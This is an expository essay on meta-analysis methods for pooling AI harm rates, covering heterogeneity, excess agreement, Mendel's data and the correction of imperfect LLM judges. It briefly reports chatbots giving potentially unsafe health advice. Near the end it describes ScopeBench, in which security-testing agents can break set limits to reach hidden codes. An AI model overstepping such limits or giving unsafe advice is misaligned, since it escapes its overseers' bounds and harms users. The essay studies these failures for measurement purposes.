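The same 1,200 cases yield intervals of 14–18% and 1–73% because the two intervals are for different quantities. The narrow one is for the average harm rate of these six procedures if each team drew more prompts of the same kind, so it would be the right interval for someone who cared only about these six. The wide one is for the true rate under a new procedure that resembles the six about as much as they resemble one another.

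With 60 evaluations instead of six and the same τ, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to about 10–16%, but the prediction interval would still run from 2% to 51%. Extra evaluations make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't bring the true rates closer together. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this by comparing eight real trials of human albumin for critically ill patients, which showed no heterogeneity, with 80 invented studies whose results varied wildly. They gave the invented set exactly the same average and standard error as the real one, so the two sets would look identical in a summary that reported only those numbers.

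The limits of 0.8% and 73% are rough. Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* that using k − 2 degrees of freedom has no convincing theoretical basis, and that one widely used program uses the normal distribution by default. Cochrane's *Introduction to new random effects methods in RevMan*, the guide to its software for medical reviews, lists the normal distribution and a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With everything else unchanged, the upper limit for our six evaluations is 54% with the normal distribution, 69% with k − 1 and 73% with k − 2. Estimating τ² by restricted maximum likelihood instead raises it to 77%.

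A 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true rates on average over many meta-analyses, but any particular interval may cover far more or far less. Matrai and colleagues simulated how much this coverage varies and concluded that the interval can't support reliable inferences when there are few studies. For our six evaluations, I would take 1–73% to mean that a new test could find almost any rate, and put no weight on the exact limits.

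### What I² measures

Reviews report I² far more prominently than τ. It is the share of Q in excess of what sampling error would produce:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the six evaluations, I-squared is 105/110, or 95.5%. When Q is below k − 1, the formula gives a negative number, which analysts report as 0%. For instance, in the health study with 16 models, a smaller comparison of six models gave a chi-squared of 4.90, where 5 would be expected. The formula would give −2%, which would be reported as 0%.

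It is tempting to read 95.5% as an amount of spread, but I² only compares the spread of the true rates with the sampling error. Its conceptual form is

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the sampling variance of a typical evaluation. Larger evaluations have a smaller σ², so I² rises even if the harm rates don't change at all:

| Cases per evaluation | Rates found | Q | τ (log-odds) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
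| 100 | 3, 8, 9, 15, 22, 41% | 55 | 0.94 | 90.9% |
| 200 | 3, 8, 9, 15, 22, 41% | 110 | 0.96 | 95.5% |
| 2,000 | 3, 8, 9, 15, 22, 41% | 1,101 | 0.99 | 99.5% |

I² can also be high when results agree well enough for most purposes. Six evaluations of 40,000 cases each, with rates of 9, 9.5, 10, 10, 10.5 and 11%, would have an I² of about 95%. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) reports a Q of 518,042 from 20 studies of sentiment analysis, the task of telling whether a text is positive or negative. Its pooled accuracy is 80%, with an interval from 75% to 85%. A Q that large mainly reflects the enormous size of the test sets. We would need τ or a prediction interval to know whether accuracy varied by 2 points or 20.

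I² is harder to interpret for proportions than for the drug trials that made it popular. Migliavaca, Stein and colleagues (2022) found that meta-analyses of prevalence, the share of people who have a disease, often have a high I² even when the real differences are modest. Across 134 such meta-analyses, the median I² was 96.9%. The labels "low", "moderate" and "high" for I² values of 25, 50 and 75% were a tentative suggestion for randomized trials, and under them nearly every prevalence review would count as "high". A harm rate is also a proportion, so a high I² in a safety review is unsurprising. Migliavaca and colleagues advise reviewers to report a prediction interval, which gives the expected range of results.

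### How uncertain I² is

I² depends on which of the many estimators of τ² and which of the several definitions of a typical σ² the analyst uses. For 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis, these choices give an I² anywhere from 47.4% to 94.2%, while the standard formula gives 92.1%. The I² for our six evaluations is less sensitive to these choices, but it still falls from 95.5% to 81% if we divide the same τ² by the plain variance of the six log-odds.

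Having too few studies causes more trouble in practice. *Uncertainty in heterogeneity estimates in meta-analyses* (Ioannidis, Patsopoulos and Evangelou, 2007) reports confidence intervals for I² in 1,011 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane database. Each had at least four studies, and the median was seven. Among those with an I² of 25% or less, 83% had an interval that reached 50% or more. Among those with an I² of at least 50%, 67% had an interval that reached down to 25% or lower.

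In 373 of the meta-analyses, I² was exactly 0%. The upper confidence limit for I² was above 33% in all of them and at least 50% in 81% of them. The pooled safety rate for ChatGPT's answers on hip surgery also had an I² of 0%, but it came from only four data sets. For any four results with an I² of 0%, a standard approximation gives an upper limit of about 85%, so the 0% was almost no evidence that the true rates were equal.

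Reviewers can also produce a low I² by removing the studies that disagree. Ioannidis and colleagues describe a review of corticosteroids for Kawasaki disease in which I² was 59% until the reviewers excluded the two most discordant studies, when it fell to 0%, with an interval up to 56%. The reviewers concluded that the drugs consistently halved the risk of coronary aneurysms. Two larger randomized trials followed. One found no effect on the coronary arteries, and the other found an 80% reduction in abnormalities. Ramadanov and colleagues report that leaving out one study lowered I² to 0% in some of their analyses of ChatGPT, and they take the stable pooled figures as a sign of robustness. The pooled figures may well be robust, but the lower I² isn't evidence of that, because dropping the most unusual result nearly always makes the remaining ones look more alike.

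### Why harm rates are awkward to pool

Ordinary meta-analysis treats each study's sampling variance as known and unrelated to the result. Neither is true for a proportion. The variance p(1 − p)/n depends on the rate p, so an evaluation's weight depends on its observed rate, including any chance error in that rate.

The direction of the effect depends on the scale. In plain percentages, the 3% result has a smaller variance and gets 8.3 times the weight of the 41% result. In log-odds, the 41% result gets 8.3 times the weight instead. If we wrongly apply the common-rate model to our six evaluations, the pooled rate is 9.5% in percentages and 20.2% in log-odds, compared with 16.3% from adding up the cases. Each evaluation has 200 cases, so none of this comes from differences in size. The varying-rate model reduces the problem because its weights are nearly equal when τ² is large.

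Zero counts cause a different failure. If the first team had found no harmful outputs, its log-odds would be minus infinity and its variance infinite. Analysts usually add a small constant to the counts, often 0.5. That would turn 0 in 200 into a rate of 0.25%, while a constant of 0.1 would give 0.05%, and the difference would come entirely from the choice of constant. This problem will be common in safety reviews because well-defended models often produce no harmful outputs on a short test.

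Statisticians have tried to avoid both problems with the arcsine transformation, arcsin(√p), whose variance is about 1/(4n) whatever the rate, and which works at zero. For the six evaluations it gives every team the same weight and a pooled rate of 14.5%. A refinement by Freeman and Tukey, the double arcsine, keeps the variance even steadier by averaging two arcsines:

½ [arcsin √(a/(n + 1)) + arcsin √((a + 1)/(n + 1))]

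The refinement became popular, but *n* appears in its formula, so converting the pooled value back to a percentage requires a single sample size, and a meta-analysis has many. The usual choice is their harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest studies. Schwarzer, Chemaitelly and colleagues (2019), in *Seriously misleading results using inverse of Freeman-Tukey double arcsine transformation in meta-analysis*, tried this on five studies of hepatitis C in Nepal, with between 29 and more than 200,000 people. The harmonic mean was 85, and the pooled prevalence came out as exactly zero, with an interval from zero to zero, although every study had found infections. The plain arcsine transformation gave 1.94 infections per 1,000 people.

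Doi and Xu answer the criticisms of the method in *The Freeman–Tukey double arcsine transformation for the meta-analysis of proportions* (2021) and use a simulation to argue that it remains a valuable way to stabilize the variance. Röver and Friede (2022), in *Double arcsine transform not appropriate for meta-analysis*, reply that no repair of the back-conversion can help, because the formula has already put studies of different sizes on different scales. In the Nepal data, 32 infections in 16,557 people is a higher rate than 1 in 676, but it gets the lower transformed value. Röver and Friede also show that pooling four studies that each find exactly 10%, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases, can yield a confidence interval that excludes 10%. I find their argument convincing. The flaw does little harm if the sample sizes are similar, but the plain arcsine avoids it with no real drawback.

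Schwarzer and colleagues prefer a binomial mixed model, which works with the counts directly:

aᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, pᵢ)

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = θ + uᵢ

Here θ and uᵢ mean the same as in the varying-rate model, but in log-odds. The model needs no added constant and no approximate variances. It can also lead to a different conclusion about heterogeneity. For the Nepal data, the ordinary log-odds method gave a τ of 1.18 and a pooled prevalence of 4.27 per 1,000, while the mixed model gave a τ of zero and a pooled prevalence of 1.95 per 1,000. The difference came from two small studies with one infection each, whose intervals the ordinary method had made far too narrow. With counts that low, a reviewer should try both methods before saying anything about agreement.

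### Language models on nursing exams

*Performance of large language models on nursing licensure examinations* (Amankwaa, Odoom and colleagues, 2026) pooled 12 studies in which ten language models answered 13,870 multiple-choice questions from nursing exams. The studies measured accuracy, but the same statistics apply to harm rates. The pooled accuracy was 69.6%, with a confidence interval from 65.6% to 73.6%, a prediction interval from 43.8% to 95.3% and an I² of 98%.

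A similar review of dental exams shows again that I² is a poor guide to spread. *Accuracy of Large Language Models in Answering Dental Examination Questions* (Dashti, Khosraviani and colleagues, 2026) pooled 39 studies and found an accuracy of 63.7% and an I² of 91.5%. This I² is lower than the 98% for nursing, yet the prediction interval is wider, from 29.7% to 91.7%. Many of the dental studies used 50 questions or fewer, so sampling error makes up a larger share of their variation. The largest used 1,461 questions, and the review used the Freeman–Tukey transformation, so the objection about mismatched scales applies to its figures.

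One argument for pooling such results is that an average can be useful even when the results differ. Higgins and colleagues note that the average effect of a treatment may be what a health care provider most needs, and they regard heterogeneity as something to measure and report, without needing to test whether it exists. A hospital that treats thousands of patients will experience something like the average. On this view, the 69.6% is harmless as long as the prediction interval appears next to it.

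In *Meta-analysis of prevalence*, Migliavaca and colleagues take the opposing view that a pooled prevalence is "truly informative only if there is no substantial heterogeneity" among the contexts. The heterogeneity in the nursing review is substantial. GPT-3.5 averaged 60.4% and GPT-4 77.2%, while a version of GPT customized for nursing reached 93.6% in its one study. Nobody uses a blend of these models, and the pooled average depends on which ones researchers happened to test. Equal numbers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results would average 68.8%, while three GPT-4 results for every GPT-3.5 result would average 73.0%. The hospital's average describes its own patients, but the review's 69.6% average doesn't describe any group of users or exams.

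A more precise objection is that the varying-rate model requires the true values to be exchangeable. Higgins and colleagues explain that this means we have no reason, before seeing the results, to expect one value to be higher than another. If we know that some feature matters, the assumption can hold only among results that share it. We would have expected GPT-4 to beat GPT-3.5, so the overall average doesn't meet this requirement, whatever the value of I².

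Separating the results by model accounts for only some of the disagreement. I² remained between 94% and 98% within the GPT versions. GPT-4 scored 92.4% on American practice questions in one study and 70.3% on Chinese national exams in another, so even GPT-4 alone has no single accuracy on nursing exams. Amankwaa and colleagues found no significant difference between exam systems, but each system had so few studies that this is only weak evidence that the systems don't differ.

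The confidence interval of 65.6–73.6% is probably also too narrow. The reviewers extracted a separate result for each model, and the widths of their two intervals imply a τ of about 13 percentage points and roughly 40 pooled results. Many of these must share a study and its questions, yet the standard model treats them as independent. Counting the 12 studies as the independent units would nearly double the standard error. The usual remedy is a multilevel model, which groups results by study.

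Amankwaa and colleagues also take the match between their average accuracy of 69.6% and the 70.1% from an earlier review of health licensing exams as confirmation that accuracy is moderate across health care. But accuracies on such exams range from 18.3% to 100%. Two averages over a range that wide can easily agree because both reviews drew on the same generation of models in similar proportions. I would drop the 69.6% and keep the separate figures for each model, with prediction intervals where there are enough studies.

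## Testing for too little variation

Reviewers usually check only whether Q is too large, but it can also be too small. Suppose six teams each test an AI system on 200 cases and count 20, 20, 21, 20, 19 and 20 harmful outputs. If the true harm rate is 10%, sampling error alone should give the counts a standard deviation of 4.2. Counts of 14, 17, 20, 20, 23 and 26 have that standard deviation.

### The left-tailed test

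The usual heterogeneity test is right-tailed. It gives the probability that sampling error alone would produce a Q at least as large as the observed one. The left-tailed test gives the probability of a Q at least as small. If six evaluations share one true rate, Q roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of results, and falls below 0.55 only about 1% of the time.

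In the example, the four teams with 20 harmful outputs contribute almost nothing to Q. The teams with 21 and 19 lie 0.054 and 0.057 from the average in log-odds, and their weights are 18.8 and 17.2, so

Q ≈ 18.8 × 0.054² + 17.2 × 0.057² ≈ 0.11

A Q this small would occur about once in 5,000 sets of six evaluations (a probability of about 0.0002). That figure comes from the chi-square curve, which is only an approximation here because harmful outputs come in whole numbers. Counting the ways 120 harmful outputs can fall among six teams with 200 cases each gives a probability of about 0.0005. Either way, sampling error would rarely produce such even results.

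I² doesn't reveal this. Its formula gives about −4,400% here, but the cut-off at zero makes that look the same as a Q close to its expected value:

| Harmful outputs in 200 | Q | Probability of a Q this small | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 20, 21, 20, 19, 20 | 0.11 | 0.0002 | 0% |
| 14, 17, 20, 20, 23, 26 | 4.9 | 0.57 | 0% |
| 6, 16, 18, 30, 44, 82 | 110 | almost 1 | 95.5% |

The first two sets both add up to 120 in 1,200, and τ is zero for both. A review that gave only the pooled rate (10.0%), its confidence interval (8.3–11.7%) and I² (0%) would describe them identically.

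The test needs more than a couple of evaluations. Two teams that each test 200 cases at a true rate of 10% will get the same count about one time in 15, so even an exact match between two results is weak evidence that something is wrong.

### How often medical reviews agree too well

In *Extreme between-study homogeneity in meta-analyses could offer useful insights*, Ioannidis, Trikalinos and Zintzaras (2006) proposed that meta-analysts look for excess agreement as well as excess disagreement. They suggested a cut-off of 0.01 for the left-tailed probability, to keep false alarms rare. They applied the test to 11,803 meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes from the Cochrane Library, of which 143 (1.21%) had a probability below 0.01 and 1,004 (8.50%) had one below 0.10.

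Those shares are close to what chance would produce. If the studies in every meta-analysis had shared one true effect, about 118 meta-analyses would have fallen below 0.01 and 1,180 below 0.10. Real heterogeneity raises Q and makes low values rarer, which may be why the second share is below 10%. Chance could therefore account for most of the 143, and a reviewer who checks a hundred meta-analyses would expect to find about one that looks suspiciously uniform.

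Ioannidis and colleagues also found examples that could have causes other than chance, such as using the chi-square approximation where it doesn't hold. As an alternative, they built a test that simulates many sets of studies with a common effect and records how often Q is as low as the observed value. The chi-square approximation is poor when harmful outputs are rare, as they are for well-defended AI models. If six teams each expect one harmful output in 200 cases, and the reviewer adds the customary 0.5 to the counts, Q averages about half of the 5 expected under the chi-square distribution. The results would then look too uniform even if nothing were wrong.

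A second cause is the choice of effect measure. Trials in patients with very different baseline risks can have nearly the same risk ratios but different risk differences.

A third innocent cause of low variation is stratification by something that strongly predicts the outcome. Suppose every team takes 20 prompts from a category in which the model fails 90% of the time and 180 from categories in which it fails 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is about 10%, but the standard deviation of the number of failures is only 1.9, because most of the variation lies between the categories and every team uses the same mix. The usual formula gives 4.2, so Q averages about 1 instead of 5. Stratifying this way is good experimental design, but honest results would look suspicious to anyone who didn't account for it.

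The remaining listed causes are correlated data, such as evaluations that share errors, and bias or fraud. A low left-tailed probability doesn't identify which cause is at work, so it is a reason to check how the teams got their results. No published review of AI safety evaluations appears to have used the test.

### Mendel's peas

The most famous case of excess agreement comes from Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas. Between 1856 and 1863, he grew around 29,000 plants and crossed ones that differed in a single trait, such as round or wrinkled seeds. All the first-generation offspring showed one form, which he called dominant. When these hybrids fertilized themselves, about three quarters of the next generation showed the dominant form. For seed shape, he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. His theory also predicted that two thirds of the plants with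 the dominant form in this generation would be hybrids, a ratio of 2 hybrids to 1 non-hybrid.

According to Radick (2022), in *Mendel the fraud?*, the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon was the first person to notice how well Mendel's counts fitted the expected ratios. In 1901 Weldon calculated the range within which half of all repetitions of each experiment should fall. For seed shape it was 25 seeds either side of 5,493. Half of Mendel's results should have fallen outside their ranges, but almost none did. "He is either a black liar, or a wonderful man," Weldon wrote to the statistician Karl Pearson. Weldon also thought that sorting each pea into one of two color categories had hidden a lot of real variation, since other breeders had found seeds of intermediate color.

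The statistician Ronald Fisher made the full calculation in 1936. For each experiment, he squared the difference between the observed and predicted counts and divided the result by the variance expected from chance. The sum of these values is a chi-square statistic. It works like Q, except that it measures distance from a theoretical ratio instead of from the average of the results, so its expected value is the full number of independent comparisons.

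| Experiments | Expected chi-square | Observed | Probability of a fit this close |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trait, 3:1 ratio | 7 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| One trait, 2:1 ratio | 8 | 5.2 | 0.26 |
| Two traits | 8 | 2.8 | 0.06 |
| Make-up of egg and pollen cells | 15 | 3.7 | 0.0013 |
| Three traits | 26 | 15.3 | 0.05 |
| Variation between single plants | 20 | 12.5 | 0.10 |
| All | 84 | 41.6 | 0.00007 |

Only one of the six groups is remarkable by itself, but all six fit better than expected. If Mendel's theory was right and he reported everything, the chance of the combined fit being this good was 7 in 100,000, the figure that started the controversy.

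*The Mendel-Fisher Controversy* (Franklin, 2008) explains Fisher's second argument. To find out whether a plant was a hybrid, Mendel grew ten of its seeds and called it pure if all ten offspring showed the dominant form. A hybrid has a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of being counted as pure under this test, so Mendel should have found about 1.7 hybrids for every pure plant. He reported 399 hybrids and 201 pure plants, a ratio of 1.99 to 1. His hybrid count was 1.8 standard deviations above the correct expectation of about 378, and almost exactly matched the incorrect 2 to 1 ratio he expected. A gap that size isn't rare enough to prove much, but it suggests that the counts followed what Mendel expected to see.

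Fisher concluded that most of the data had been "falsified so as to agree closely with Mendel's expectations", and suspected an assistant who knew what Mendel wanted. The accusation caused little public argument until the 1960s. Radick attributes this in part to the Cold War, when Western geneticists were defending Mendel's theory against its Soviet opponents. Since then, scholars have published at least 50 papers on the dispute.

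In *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, Pires and Branco (2010) sort the replies to Fisher into three groups. Some critics said the calculation was wrong, but every check has confirmed it. Pires and Branco simulated the whole series of experiments a million times and got an even smaller probability, 2 in 100,000. Others thought the test was too demanding and analyzed the data in different ways, but they also found the fit too good. The largest group accepted the calculation and questioned its assumptions. Perhaps pea pollen forms in a way that makes the counts vary less than independent draws would. Perhaps Mendel stopped counting when the ratio looked right, discarded plants he thought foreign pollen had contaminated, or classified doubtful seeds in favor of his theory. He may also have published only some of his experiments.

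Pires and Branco turned the last idea into a model. They divided Mendel's data into 84 yes-or-no experiments and gave each one a p-value, the probability of a deviation from the predicted ratio at least as large as the observed one. A poor fit has a low p-value. If the theory is right and the experimenter reports everything, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Mendel's data had too few low p-values and too many high ones.

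Now suppose that an experimenter repeats any experiment whose p-value is below some limit α and reports only the better of the two results. For a reported p-value to be at most x, where x is below α, both attempts must have come out at or below x. This has probability x × x. For x above α, a similar argument gives a straight line:

F(x) = x² for x ≤ α

F(x) = (1 + α)x − α for x > α

Pires and Branco found that an α of about 0.2 fitted Mendel's p-values best. With that limit, only 4% of the reported p-values should be below 0.2, instead of 20%.

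Repeating one experiment in five could explain odds of 2 in 100,000 because the worst-fitting fifth of experiments contributes, on average, about 65% of a chi-square total. Replacing each of those experiments with the better of two attempts lowers the expected total from 84 to about 43, close to Fisher's 41.6. In Pires and Branco's simulations of this model, a fit at least as good as Mendel's occurred about 34% of the time. When the simulated experimenter chose at random which experiments to repeat, Mendel's fit still looked too good, even with nearly half of the experiments repeated.

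Under the model, an experimenter can produce far too much agreement without altering any counts. Whether Mendel did so is less certain. Pires and Branco don't insist that their model is literally true, and one of Mendel's reports contradicts it. When a pod-color experiment gave 60 hybrids and 40 pure plants, Mendel thought the ratio too far from 2 to 1, repeated the experiment and got 65 to 35. The first result has a p-value of 0.157, low enough that he would have left it out under the model, but he published both. Franklin takes this as a sign that Mendel hid nothing. Pires and Branco point to later passages in which Mendel mentions further experiments and says they agreed with the rest, but gives no figures.

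Mendel's laws were correct even though his published figures fit them improbably well. The fit was evidence about how the figures came to be published, and it didn't settle whether 3 to 1 was the right ratio. Similarly, six harm rates that agree too closely may still be near the truth, but we can't count them as six independent measurements.

### When unanimity lowers confidence

A left-tailed probability of 0.0002 is the chance of seeing agreement at least this close if nothing is wrong, not the chance that nothing is wrong. To get the probability that something is wrong, we also need to know how common hidden failures are and how often they produce such agreement. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) did this kind of calculation for a police line-up.

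In their example, the suspect is guilty with probability 50% before any witness looks at the line-up. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then add a small chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect is the only person who matches the description. In a biased line-up, every witness picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. If c is the chance of bias, the probability that *n* witnesses all pick the suspect is

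if guilty: (1 − c) × 0.52ⁿ + c × 0.9ⁿ

if innocent: (1 − c) × 0.133ⁿ + c × 0.9ⁿ

Because guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt is the first line divided by the sum of the two:

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | No chance of bias | Bias in 1 of 10,000 line-ups | Bias in 1 of 100 line-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 93.8% |
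| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 97.7% | 58.5% |

If one line-up in 100 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Ten unanimous witnesses leave the court with little more evidence of guilt than it had before the first one. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Honest witnesses often fail to recognize a guilty person, so ten correct identifications in a row have a probability of only about 0.0014 in a fair line-up, compared with 0.35 in a biased one. A long unanimous run is therefore evidence that the line-up is biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

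Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. The Talmud gives a different reason for the rule, which is that the judges must wait a day in case new points for the defense turn up. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that judges who discuss a case are not independent, so they don't take their figures for the court literally.

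The result depends heavily on the assumption that a failure affects every witness at once. Suppose instead that each witness separately had a 1% chance of seeing a biased line-up. One identification would then be slightly weaker evidence than in a fair line-up, but ten would still put the probability of guilt above 99.99%. The result also depends on the assumption that identifications from a biased line-up carry no information about guilt. If witnesses in a biased line-up still picked guilty suspects a little more often than innocent ones, confidence would fall at first and then rise again as more witnesses agreed.

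The same calculation applies to the six evaluations with 19 to 21 harmful outputs. Suppose that in one of every 100 sets of six evaluations, a shared failure, such as unknowingly grading the same saved outputs, gives all the teams nearly the same result. Suppose too that such a failure produces agreement this close half of the time, while independent testing produces it with an exact probability of 0.0005. Seeing this agreement then raises the probability of a shared failure from 1% to about 91%. If shared failures occur in only one set in 10,000, the probability rises from 0.01% to about 9%. The left-tailed test supplies only the 0.0005, and nobody has good estimates for AI safety evaluations of how often shared failures occur or how often they produce agreement this close.

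### Three chatbot studies near 10%

In a real example from 2026, researchers in three studies asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao health questions. In each study, five reviewers marked every answer as safe or, if an error or omission could plausibly lead to harm, potentially unsafe. Gong, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, asked about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection. Half of the potentially unsafe answers overstated or oversimplified what a vaccine offers. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, asked about painful nerve damage from diabetes, and the most serious failures included advice to soak a numb foot in warm water. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, information quality,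 readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, asked about recurrent mouth ulcers, and some answers were too reassuring about ulcers that don't heal.

| Study | Questions × chatbots | Potentially unsafe | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 20 × 5 | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | 60 × 5 | 28 of 300 | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 30 × 5 | 16 of 150 | 10.7% |

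The counts are consistent within each paper. The unsafe answers for each chatbot add up to 10 in the first study and 16 in the third, and the counts for the eight subject areas in the second add up to 28.

The pooled rate is 54 in 550, or 9.8%, and Q is about 0.2 on 2 degrees of freedom. With 2 degrees of freedom, the left-tailed probability has a simple formula:

1 − e^(−Q/2) = 1 − e^(−0.103) ≈ 0.10

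Chance alone would produce agreement this close about one time in ten, which is unremarkable. If we again start with a 1% chance of a shared failure, and such a failure would produce agreement this close half of the time, then seeing the agreement raises the chance of a shared failure only to about 5%.

The calculation treats all 550 answers as independent, but they aren't, because five chatbots answered each question. In the mouth-ulcer study, the 16 unsafe answers came from 10 of the 30 questions, while independent failures would have been spread across about 13. Some questions were evidently harder for several chatbots, so the true sampling error is larger than the formula gives. If the variance were twice as large, Q would be about 0.1 and the probability 0.05, still well above the 0.01 cut-off.

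Nothing here suggests wrongdoing, and there are ordinary reasons for the three rates to be similar. The studies tested the same five chatbot brands and used nearly the same definition of an unsafe answer. Zhaole Gong, a coauthor of all three papers, entered the questions in each study, with a colleague's help in the diabetes study. The reviewers differed, with child-health specialists in the first study, pain specialists in the second and dental clinicians in the third. The three results are therefore only partly independent.

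Even the 10% is hard to interpret, because these studies were chosen for their similar rates. A left-tailed test is valid only if the studies were chosen without regard to their results. Ten studies can be grouped into 120 trios, and if all ten shared one true rate, about 12 of those trios would have a left-tailed probability below 0.10 by chance.

The result depends heavily on which studies are included. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a fourth study, put 46 questions about shingles to five chatbots, four of them from the same brands. Five dermatologists rated the 230 answers, and at least three of them judged 66 (28.7%) potentially unsafe. Including this study raises Q from 0.2 to 41 (on 3 degrees of freedom) and I² from 0% to 93%. Its design is so similar to the others that a reviewer would have no good reason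 to leave it out. The rate might be higher because the questions deliberately covered dangerous situations, because the dermatologists voted while the other panels discussed each case until they agreed, or because shingles is a harder subject for chatbots. The published results don't separate these explanations.

### Comparing results with the spread that methods should cause

The left-tailed test assumes that all the teams used the same method. When their prompts, judges or thresholds differ, the more useful comparison is with the total spread we would expect, including the part that comes from differences in method. If *m* is the standard deviation that those differences should cause, in percentage points, we can replace Q with

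Qₘ = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² / (SEᵢ² + m²)

and look it up in the same chi-square distribution. Here p̄ is the average of the results, weighted by 1/(SEᵢ² + m²). When *m* is zero, this is the ordinary test in percentages instead of log-odds.

The difference is easiest to see with the unremarkable set of six counts: 14, 17, 20, 20, 23 and 26, each out of 200 (7% to 13%). Each rate has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points.

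| Expected spread from methods (*m*) | Qₘ | Probability of results this close |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 | 58% |
| 2 points | 2.6 | 25% |
| 5 points | 0.8 | 2% |
| 8.8 points | 0.3 | 0.2% |

The first row is the ordinary left-tailed test, and these results pass it easily. Their agreement would be unsurprising if the six teams had used the same method, but it is surprisingly close if their methods should have moved the rates by 5 points or more. Neither I² nor the ordinary test can detect this kind of excess agreement. It is probably more common than near-identical results, because the results only have to be somewhat closer than the teams' methods allow.

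*m* is difficult to choose. The last row uses the spread from Zhang's 12 wordings for DeepSeek V3. If it used the 0.7 points for GPT-4.1 instead, the new test would hardly differ from the old one. A reviewer therefore needs an estimate of *m* for the system being evaluated, ideally from an experiment that varies the method and keeps the system fixed. The reviewer should settle on that estimate before seeing the results. Without one, giving the probability for several values of *m*, as in the table, is more honest than picking a single value.

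For the three chatbot studies, an *m* of 5 points would lower the probability of such close agreement from 10% to about 1.5%. But 5 points may be too high, because studies with the same chatbots and nearly the same definition of harm should differ less than unrelated ones. The shingles study's rate is 19 points above their pooled rate, which suggests that *m* could be far higher when another team chooses the questions and the reviewers.

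## How shared judges and prompts produce false agreement

Evaluations can agree too closely even when no one hides or repeats a result. Teams that use the same imperfect judge or the same prompts share some of their errors, and an error that moves every result in the same direction causes no visible disagreement.

### One imperfect judge

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it labels harmful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly labels harmful. If α is the true harm rate, harmful outputs add TPR × α to the observed rate and safe outputs add FPR × (1 − α):

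observed rate = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α

A perfectly safe system would still get a measured harm rate equal to the judge's false positive rate (FPR), and the difference between any two systems' true harm rates is multiplied by the judge's true positive rate (TPR) minus its FPR. For example, if a judge has a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.15, a system with a true harm rate of 2% scores 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.98, or 16.3%, and one with a true rate of 30% scores 34.5%. The 28-point gap shrinks to 18 points, and a system 15 times as harmful as the other appears only about twice as harmful.

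Judge errors hide differences between systems most when harm rates are low. Suppose six systems have true rates of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5%, and each answers 200 prompts. Although the true rates span a tenfold range, the rates observed with this judge would run only from about 15% to 18%. Pearson's chi-squared would average about 17 with a perfect judge, well above the 11.1 needed for a significant difference. With this judge it would average about 6, close to the average of 5 for six equally safe systems.

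A judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) labeled 44% of 120 medical answers unsafe, while the majority of human reviewers found 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every unsafe answer, but the figures imply that it also labeled about 40% of the safe answers unsafe. A model that never gave an unsafe answer would therefore have received an unsafe rate of about 40% from this judge, close to the 44% it reported here.

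A judge that misses most failures also makes systems look alike. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines agents that carry out transactions for users, reports a true positive rate of roughly 0.2 for one judge. If such a judge made no false positives, true failure rates of 1% and 6% would appear as 0.2% and 1.2%. With 50 cases per system, there is about a 50% chance that the judge would find no failures in either system.

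### Correcting for the judge

Solving the equation for α gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an error-prone test:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the observed 16.3%, the formula gives (0.163 − 0.15) / 0.65, or 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to language-model judges. Evaluators estimate the true positive rate and false positive rate from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labeled.

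The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 200 cases, the 16.3% has a standard error of 2.6 points. Dividing by 0.65 raises it to 4.0 points, twice the corrected rate. The result also depends heavily on the FPR. If the judge's FPR were 0.13 instead of 0.15, the same 16.3% would correspond to a true rate of 4.9%. When the TPR equals the FPR, the denominator is zero and the judge's labels contain no information about the true rate.

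*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) used the correction in a study of AI agents that test websites for security holes. Each of the 30 tasks sets a limit, such as not changing who owns a support ticket, and hides a code that the agent can reach only by breaking that limit, so any agent that submits the code has broken it. For all other runs, a language-model judge reads the record of the agent's actions and decides whether any of them went too far.

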